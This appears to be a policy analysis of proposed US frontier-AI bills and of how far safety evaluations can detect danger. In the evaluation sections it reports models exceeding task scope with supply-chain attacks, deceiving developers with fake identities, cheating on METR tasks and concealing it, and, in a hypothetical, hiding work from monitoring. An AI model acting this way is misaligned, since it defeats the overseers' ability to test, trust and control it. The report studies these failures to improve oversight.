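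Several employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Sanders plans to revive it when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. If Congress passes it, President Trump, who opposes heavy regulation of AI, could veto it.

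A ban would still require evaluations because the bill defines superintelligence partly by what a system can do, such as surpass human abilities in most fields or disempower humanity. A system might fail tests for these abilities and still have them. Officials can avoid this problem during the pause by counting training operations instead, but algorithmic progress steadily makes any fixed threshold less reliable.

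The pause could also last much longer than "temporary" suggests, because it has no fixed end date and Congress could extend it indefinitely by failing to fund the new department. It would bind only the United States at first, although the bill would make it national policy to seek agreements with other countries. That is a reason for caution, since Barnett himself thinks that a country that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals and that lasting restraint needs international verification.

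### Useless, insufficient or harmful

If the five premises are true, testing and reporting are insufficient but not useless, because a lower bound is still information. Barnett and Thiergart also value evaluations for improving the science of AI and for giving governments shared facts when they negotiate over rules. They recommend more outside audits, with the same access developers have, and "conservative red lines", which are limits set well below the point where a test would show serious danger.

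The argument that these measures would do harm also assumes that people will trust the results more than they should. Barnett and Thiergart warn that regulation could create a false sense of security. In an essay described by Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulating models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They say AI companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". They were criticizing Amodei's proposal, which includes blocking power, so their objection also applies to measures much stronger than reporting.

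The false reassurance a test gives could outweigh its benefits. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model released without precautions does 100 units of harm. Precautions such as close monitoring would prevent half of that harm, so releasing the model untested but with precautions has an expected loss of 5. Now suppose the developer adds a test that catches 30% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm, and withholds any model that fails. If the developer keeps the precautions for models that pass, the expected loss falls to 3.5. If the developer treats a pass as proof of safety and drops them, the loss rises to 7. With these numbers, testing and then dropping the precautions is worse than not testing if the test catches fewer than half of dangerous models.

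Barnett and Thiergart don't give a case in which a company or government made this mistake with a frontier model. The closest precedent is probably the top credit ratings that reassured investors before the 2008 crash. Legislators could make a similar mistake by passing a reporting law and then considering the problem solved. But false reassurance depends on how people use a result, so there are less drastic remedies than giving up on tests. A law could require evaluators to state in every report what they didn't test and how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities. It could also specify that passing a test doesn't exempt a developer from other duties.

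### Visibility as a precondition

Supporters of the modest measures can reply that every stronger option depends on them. A government can't enforce a limit on training if it doesn't know who is training what, and it can't decide when to use emergency powers without some idea of what the latest models can do. Barnett agrees and recommends, as a minimum, mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, as well as whistleblower protections. He warns that without visibility, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. His further options include audits, interviews with staff and inspectors who work permanently inside AI companies, as they do at American nuclear plants.

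This puts him closer to the supporters of modest measures than his pessimism suggests. He aims to keep options open, which resembles the "radical optionality" that Winter and Bullock's institute, LawAI, promotes. People who support the wider plans also tend to support openness. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, a response to the AI Futures Project's plan, argues that transparency could help people learn which research is dangerous and stop doing it.

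Visibility does have to come first, but different measures need different kinds of visibility. California's SB 53 requires risk assessments and incident reports from developers, which could help officials decide whether to restrain AI. It doesn't require developers to report where AI chips are. A government that wanted to limit training would need to know that, and Barnett recommends requiring new chips to have tamper-resistant mechanisms that report their location. Unless governments require these mechanisms soon, many of the chips they would need to track will already be in use without them.

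## Proposals that add power to block or slow development

People who hold the fourth position want officials to have the tests and reports, and the power to act on bad results. On 16 September 2026, a coalition ranging from Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders that transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other signatories ask Congress to let the government set those standards. They also want independent tests both before a company uses a model internally and before it releases the model. Their approach would let companies keep building more capable models if each one met the conditions, whereas Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence altogether.

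Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed an earlier bill of this kind in 2025. It would have required developers to submit any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have had to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and those that refused would have faced steep daily fines. The bill made release conditional on compliance with the testing programme, which is much easier to establish than safety. Newer proposals also try to address cases where a developer cooperates fully but its model is still dangerous.

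### Five proposals

The most demanding of these proposals is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. Hashim and colleagues explain that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release, and that the models would have to meet government standards. The Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions against other people or companies.

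Most of this would start 18 months after the bill became law, but the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes this power as "targeted", for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system requiring developers to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verification organisations would do the testing. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and said Congress should require every developer to have them.

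The FRONTIER Act is less prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, and Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November. Each large developer would write its own safety framework, and there would be no binding federal safety standard for models. An outside auditor would certify that the company followed its framework. For the largest developers, a licensed organisation would also judge whether the framework was good enough.

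The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that orders to do so could cover models in internal use.

FRONTIER also defines a reportable incident more broadly than California's law. The July version includes the theft of a model's weights and any loss of control, even if no one is hurt, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan's revision would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement.

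Under Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act, the NSA would conduct a 30-day review for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, MeriTalk reports. A developer would need a new review after a substantial modification, which would stop it from getting a weak version approved and then upgrading it.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers, and Politico published it in October. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess AI companies and their models. A company could pay its evaluator directly as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. The department would then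 have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could halt it on its own.

| Proposal | What could block a model | Who decides | Stage | How certain the decision-maker must be | If officials are late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Missing a government standard or seeming unacceptably dangerous | Commerce Secretary | Tests before internal use and release | "Serious and immediate danger" for emergency orders; otherwise unclear | Unclear |
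| MONITOR Act | Lack of federal approval | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Before release | Unclear | The model probably has to wait |
| FRONTIER Act | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce Secretary | Development, internal use or release | The danger must be imminent | The model goes ahead |
| American AI Security Act | Failure to carry out NSA recommendations | NSA | Before release or after a major change | Unclear | The developer may release |
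| Anthropic's draft | Danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, from listed causes | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Release or deployment | The danger must be foreseeable and imminent | The model goes ahead |

A slow agency keeps safe models off the market if developers need its permission to release them, but it lets dangerous models out if developers may release them unless it objects. The American AI Security Act requires a review but allows release if the government misses its deadline, so an understaffed NSA could let models through without finishing its reviews.

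Outside these five proposals, Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has published a framework for a bill that would license the companies themselves. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress and have to renew it every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release. The framework doesn't define "AI company", so it is unclear how many businesses would need a charter.

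### One model under all five

Suppose a large American company finishes a model in February and plans to use it for its own AI research from 1 March and release it on 1 June. Careful tests would show that the model can guide a skilled person through making a dangerous virus. Evaluators estimate a 5% chance that release would lead to an attack killing more than 50 people within a year. In April, staff discover that the model has been hiding some of its work from the company's monitoring system. Assume each proposal is fully in force.

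Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test the model before 1 March, so they could find the virus problem before anyone used the model. If the model failed the government's standard, the Commerce Secretary could block its release. The evaluators would still be inside the company in April and might learn about the hidden work. But if Congress had passed the bill less than 18 months earlier, officials would have little more than the emergency power, and a 5% risk spread over a year might not count as an "immediate danger".

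Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator could refuse to approve the June release. But the licence applies to release, so it wouldn't by itself stop the company from using the model internally from March. By June, the company could have spent three months using the model to work on its successor.

Under FRONTIER, the company could go ahead on both dates if it had an adequate framework and followed it. It might have to report the hidden work, because the July version covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Officials would then have to argue that the catastrophe was imminent.

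Under the American AI Security Act, the company might give the NSA the model on 1 April. The agency would have until 1 May to review it, or 31 May if it used the 30-day extension. It could recommend stronger safeguards against questions about viruses, and the company would generally have to add them before release. If the NSA was still testing on 1 June, the company could release the model anyway. The NSA might also miss the hidden work, because its review doesn't cover loss of control.

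Under Anthropic's draft, an outside evaluator might find the virus problem but conclude that the danger wasn't imminent. If the evaluator did report it, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge. More than 50 deaths would meet the harm threshold, but a 5% chance within a year would be hard to describe as imminent. The company would probably release the model on schedule. The government would have a much better case with evidence that a particular group was about to use the model in an attack.

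### How sure officials should be

The sponsors have said more about who could block a model than about how certain that person would have to be that it is dangerous. The right threshold depends on how much harm each mistake would do. In the illustrative numbers from the case for mandatory evaluations, releasing a dangerous model does 100 units of harm and withholding a safe one does 20. With those numbers, withholding a model does less expected harm than releasing it if the chance that it is dangerous is above about 17%. If a judge applied the usual standard in American civil cases, "more likely than not", models with a risk between 17% and 50% would be released even though withholding them would do less expected harm.

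The threshold falls as the possible harm rises. If a dangerous model did 1,000 units of harm, withholding it would be worthwhile at a risk of about 2%. The threshold also falls if officials can order a short delay, which causes a much smaller loss than keeping a model off the market for good. Suppose a delay causes a loss of 2 units and gives the developer enough time to fix the problem. If the possible harm is 100 units, delaying any model with a risk above about 2% would be worthwhile. By these numbers, the model with a 5% risk should be delayed and repaired but not permanently withheld. A good law would therefore require less evidence for a short delay than for a long one.

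In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which has a graduated response of this kind. Homeland Security could order a company to limit access, reduce computing power or disable one capability before ordering a full shutdown, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Possible triggers include ten deaths or $100 million in damage from unintended AI conduct, much lower than the thresholds in Anthropic's draft. A model that sabotaged an instruction to shut down could also trigger an order, even if it hurt nobody.

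But these powers apply only after something has gone wrong. They might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, although Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, while the attack began in a test of an unreleased model.

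### Waiting periods and speed limits

A government that blocks one dangerous model may face another a few months later, so some proposals try to slow AI development as a whole. In his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive argued that progress should slow enough for safety work to keep up. WLRN reported that xAI's founder, Elon Musk, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed with him.

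In the second part, published on 30 November, Amodei outlined a possible law. Companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and meet safety thresholds before going further. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with "employee-like access", and the government could block models it considered unsafe. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The outline goes considerably further than the reported terms of the draft bill that Politico had published six weeks earlier.

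If a company must wait before using its newest model for research, the delay to its next model depends on how much the newest one speeds up the work. Suppose the newest model doubles the speed of research compared with the previous one, and the company would take 120 days to build its next model with the newest one's help. If it has to use the previous model for the first 60 days, it does only 30 days' worth of work in that time and needs another 90 days to finish, for a total of 150 days. A 90-day wait would bring the total to 165 days. If the newest model speeds up research by only 10%, a 60-day wait adds five or six days.

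So the wait would delay development only slightly while AI contributed little to research, and more as AI took over the work. It would add at most its own length to each generation. But if AI could eventually build its own successor in a week, a 60-day wait would limit a company to about six generations a year, which might be slow enough for evaluators to keep up.

A company that updates its model every week could dispute what counts as a new model. The required wait before using a new model also doesn't limit how much more capable each generation can be. And someone has to check that neither staff nor AI agents are using the new model early, which would be difficult without evaluators inside the company.

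The SAFE AI Act would limit the pace of development more directly by letting CAISI require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on capabilities targets what people are worried about, but a developer may discover only after training a model that it has exceeded the limit. Computing power is easier to count in advance, but better algorithms would weaken a limit on it. At the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, algorithms become three times as efficient each year. A company limited to doubling its training compute in that time could still make as much progress as it would with six times the compute and no better algorithms. A requirement for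 human oversight could also be weakened, because one employee could approve hundreds of changes a day without understanding them.

### Too weak or too strong

Many critics think even these proposals leave too much to the companies. Casar responded to Amodei's second essay by calling again for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Hashim and colleagues support the SAFE AI Act but think 18 months is a very long time to wait for most of it.

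Anthropic's draft has attracted the most criticism from people who usually agree with the company. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. He has a point, because the draft would take away powers the government might otherwise use. For example, an order like the one that suspended Fable 5 in June would probably need a judge's approval. Anthropic told Politico that the bill contains "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

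The judge would offer some protection against arbitrary decisions like the Fable 5 suspension, which was arguably one, but the draft's other restrictions are harder to justify. A law could let officials stop a model for a few days and then require them to defend the order in court. This would protect the company without making the government wait for permission in an emergency.

Opponents of heavier regulation want the government to have only narrow power to block AI development, or none. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* praises the bill for leaving detailed standards out of the law, where they would be hard to update, and for letting the Commerce Department intervene only when a catastrophe is imminent. President Trump went further and dismissed the AI leaders' calls for a slowdown, writing that strongly implemented regulation would drive their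 companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

It also matters who holds the power to block. Three of the five proposals would give it to the Commerce Secretary or a regulator in the same department. Lau and colleagues report that in November, House Democrats began investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Secretary Howard Lutnick's family had influenced his decisions about a major Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling chips. A department spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Whatever the investigation finds, an official who can stop one company's model and approve a competitor's will face similar suspicions, so published criteria and a quick appeal to a court would be worth having.

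A regulator also needs enough staff to use its power. In its review of a different proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology says a release requirement is effective only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with new models. It suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier companies. If Congress funds enough government evaluators, this supports the SAFE AI Act's choice to use them instead of the private ones in MONITOR and FRONTIER.

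### Where the bills stand

None of the five proposals is law. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with sponsors from both parties |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December |
| FRONTIER Act | July version introduced and sent to House committees; Trahan is promoting a revision |
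| American AI Security Act | Introduced on 10 November and sent to two House committees |
| Anthropic's draft | Circulated to lawmakers |

According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped in September that FRONTIER would get a hearing in November and could be part of a package ready for a House vote in December. He hasn't formally joined Trahan's revision. A major change is that the revision would override only weaker state laws, while the July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers. The SAFE AI Act and MONITOR would also leave stronger state laws in place. Anthropic's draft would override state rules on risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports.

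Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill in mid-September, but it isn't among the three serious bills that Hashim and colleagues counted in December. Lieu still wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the session ends.

Democrats will control both chambers in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but Senate rules usually require 60 votes to end debate. President Trump could also veto the bill. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has resisted anything that might hinder the AI industry. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators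 and as many as 31 Republican representatives.

In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and third-party audits. Congress may therefore agree on those measures well before it agrees on who should be able to stop a model.

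## How much evaluations can show

Any law that blocks a model for failing a test assumes that the test can detect the danger. Evaluators have a good record of proving that a model can do something dangerous, but they find it much harder to prove that it can't, and they can rarely say how much harm an ability would cause in practice.

### Dangers that tests have found

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test that the institute ran on the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. In one kind, capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to exploit weaknesses in a system to retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

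Real attackers have to combine many such skills, so UK AISI also built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

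Counting steps was a good choice because it can reveal a growing danger before a model is able to complete the whole attack. Opus 4.6 never took over the whole network, so it would have scored zero on a pass-or-fail test, but its average showed that it could already get halfway. Mythos Preview took over the network in three of ten attempts, which clearly shows that it can do so, but not how often it would succeed. That result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

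In September 2026, UK AISI published a test of whether models stay within the limits of a task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the institute gave OpenAI models a security exercise inside a simulation, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. It counted how often they carried out a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other programs rely on, against targets outside the exercise. GPT-5.5 never completed one, GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did in 29.2%. Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

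Some of these runs are open to interpretation. Astra often requested permission before attacking. An automatic response left the decision to Astra, which sometimes treated this as a yes. But in some of those cases, Astra wrote in its reasoning that a person probably hadn't written the response. Astra also still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope.

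OpenAI had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same two models. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI said at Astra's launch that GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond the authorised target 48% of the time in one of its tests, compared with 0% for Astra.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: model went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
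| UK AISI: model completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Both results can be right, because the tests put the models in different situations. But either test would satisfy a law that only required developers to test whether a model stays within its authorised scope, so a company could choose the one that made its new model look better. OpenAI described the independent findings in Astra's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, but Socket, a software security company, notes that OpenAI left them out of its launch announcement.

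UK AISI said that information from earlier incidents helped it assess the model. It also said that evaluators still need a way to spot failures that no earlier model has shown, which it called "an urgent and open technical question". The September test is therefore good evidence that evaluators can find a danger that has been seen before, but weaker evidence that they would find a new one.

### Why a model might fail a test it could pass

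Mythos Preview failed to complete UK AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, which tests attacks on the systems that control industrial machinery. UK AISI cautioned against reading much into this, because the model got stuck in the office part of the network before reaching the industrial part. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, soon afterwards, a newer checkpoint of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. An official who took the first result as proof that Mythos Preview couldn't attack such a network would soon have been wrong.

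The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. Completing Cooling Tower is better evidence.

Results also depend on how much evaluators spend on running the model. They usually cap the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, because long runs cost money. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 frontier models with varying amounts of computing power on seven benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. Success rates rose by up to 25% with larger budgets, according to The Decoder, and newer models gained the most. A low cap therefore understates how much a new model improves on its predecessor,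 so an evaluation meant to detect a jump in ability can miss it.

UK AISI let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, and its performance was still improving at that limit. An attacker with more money could use more tokens. METR (2026) suggests that evaluators can report the raw score if extra spending barely changes it, but that otherwise the measure has to take spending into account.

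A model can also score badly because it refused to try or because its tools broke. UK AISI found both problems when it reviewed 6,390 transcripts from its automated safety tests. A refusal and a genuine failure look the same in a table of scores, so someone has to read the transcripts to tell them apart. UK AISI also reports that international testing exercises have shown that small changes in method can have a large effect on results.

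Evaluators can fix most of these problems with more money and care, but they can't test a model with tools that nobody has built yet. New tools can make an unchanged model far more capable, as GPT-4 Turbo's improvement on CyberSecEval 2 showed. A finding that a model lacks an ability therefore covers only what people could get the model to do at the time of the test. A rule that required testing only once, before release, would miss any abilities that later tools brought out.

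### Three answers for one model

Even the rule that a capability score is a minimum has exceptions, as METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 showed.

METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it wrote submissions designed to reveal the tests METR would use to mark its work. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts to cheat.

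| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It also regards values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, which includes two of the estimates and much of the range around the third.

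Counting cheating as failure shows how well a model can do tasks as intended. But finding flaws in a test environment is a real skill, and a worrying one in a model that people might use for hacking, so this method could understate the danger. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Changing the scoring can't solve this problem, so METR would need tasks that are harder to cheat on.

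METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but it wasn't as independent as a reader might expect from an outside evaluation.

UK AISI reports that every model it has tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that models didn't reliably admit it when asked. A high score is therefore a reliable lower bound on a model's ability only if someone has checked how the model got it.

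### Models that outgrow their tests

A test is saturated when the best models score so highly that their scores no longer distinguish them. UK AISI's set of shorter hacking tasks became saturated in the spring of 2026. The longest task would take a human expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and also solved the sixth after UK AISI removed the cap of 2.5 million tokens.

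UK AISI keeps this cap although it knows the cap understates what models can do. Without it, success rates are so high that the institute can't calculate a time horizon. The cap lets it compare new models with old ones, but a government that wants to know how dangerous a model is needs the uncapped result.

Evaluators can respond by building harder tests, but this takes time. UK AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger defences than The Last Ones, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. The designers left no deliberate way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that they expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

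On 1 December 2026, UK AISI announced that two models had solved Zero Energy, a simulated network, the first time it used the test. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it was able to finish, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a successful run as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. To get in, the models ran experiments and built their own tools, which UK AISI hadn't seen models do in its earlier simulated networks.

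UK AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the models can probably do more, which is reasonable because larger budgets or human help could improve their performance. But Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a router error by the institute let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, so they started from what UK AISI described as a position of "assumed compromise". The results are therefore a minimum for an attacker who already has a way into the network, but they may overstate what the models can do for one who starts outside.

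Some tests are still hard enough to measure further improvement in AI models. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, uses real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at the easy, medium and hard levels, but that most medium and hard challenges remained unsolved and neither model solved any at the highest level. Tests on real products are harder for a model to master than a fixed set of puzzles, but they can reveal new vulnerabilities that someone then has to fix.

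The failed prediction about Zero Energy also matters for rules that rely on forecasts. Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators could earn trust in their forecasts through a good track record, but had none as of 2024. In this case, one of the best-resourced evaluators in the world underestimated how quickly models would improve. This is only one mistake, but it is a reason to leave a wide safety margin in any rule that lets a developer continue until its models approach a dangerous level.

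### From a score to a risk

Even a perfect measure of ability wouldn't show how likely a model is to cause harm. The Zero Energy simulation had no human defenders, real users or cloud services, and UK AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation today, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He still advised organisations to strengthen their defences urgently, and said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

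A rough calculation shows how much the score leaves out. Suppose people try to use a model for 1,000 attacks in a year, and its score is 30%, meaning that 30% of its attacks on an undefended network succeed. If 10% of the attempts get past the developer's safeguards, and defenders fail to stop half of the attacks that would otherwise work, about 15 succeed. If only 1% get past the safeguards and defenders fail to stop a tenth, the expected number is 0.3, which is 50 times smaller even though the model's score is the same. Doubling the score would only double the expected number of successful attacks. These numbers are invented, and officials rarely have good estimates of the real ones.

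The gap between test results and real-world performance may be larger in biology, where knowing what to do is only part of the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet.

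The models did well on biology benchmarks, but only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, such as growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

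The trial is good evidence that benchmark scores can overstate how much a model helps a beginner in the lab, but it isn't strong evidence that the models gave no help. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the completion rate to about a fifth of what it would otherwise have been, or nearly tripling it. Trained biologists might benefit more or less than the beginners in the trial. The models dated from mid-2025, and developers had released more capable ones by the time the results came out in February 2026. Benchmarks take hours or days to run, so regulators will probably keep relying on them for quick decisions and on trials to check whether the scores reflect how much models help in practice.

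A regulator also needs to know how much risk is acceptable, and companies have mostly avoided saying. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without attaching measurable conditions. Without a stated limit, a company can call the risk acceptable after almost any test result.

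### Failures too rare to see

Some dangers might appear once in a thousand uses or once in a million. Suppose a model fails with the same probability, *p*, on every use. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 1%, the chance of 300 runs without a failure is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. So after 300 such runs, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. But at a rate of 1%, the model would still fail about 10,000 times in a million uses.

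A useful shortcut is that the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean runs.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | About 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate could be far lower than these limits, or even zero, and the test can't distinguish between these possibilities. A model that would fail 100 times in a million uses has a 97% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure.

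More runs would help, but long tests are expensive. At $168 each, 300 runs of Zero Energy would cost about $50,000, and 3 million would cost about $500 million. Only short, cheap tests can be run in much larger numbers. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks of the kind its own staff give to its models. According to Socket, this produced 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate was about 630 per million tasks, so 300 runs would probably have produced no serious flags.

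The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use, which is often untrue. An evaluator who runs ten scenarios 30 times each has 300 runs, but if the model's behaviour depends mostly on the scenario, they provide little more information than ten runs would. Even if the model passes all ten scenarios, it could still fail in about a quarter of the situations it meets. Finding a scenario that triggers a failure can therefore matter much more than repeating scenarios that don't. The dependence on scenario may help explain how the same model could have a serious flag in fewer than 0.1% of simulated everyday tasks and attack out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of UK AISI's runs.

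More runs don't solve every problem either, because models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

### What a rule could fix

UK AISI could measure Astra's hacking ability only because OpenAI provided a version without the usual filters. METR also received a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails, along with the model's raw written reasoning. A law could guarantee this access and stop a developer from withdrawing it after a bad result.

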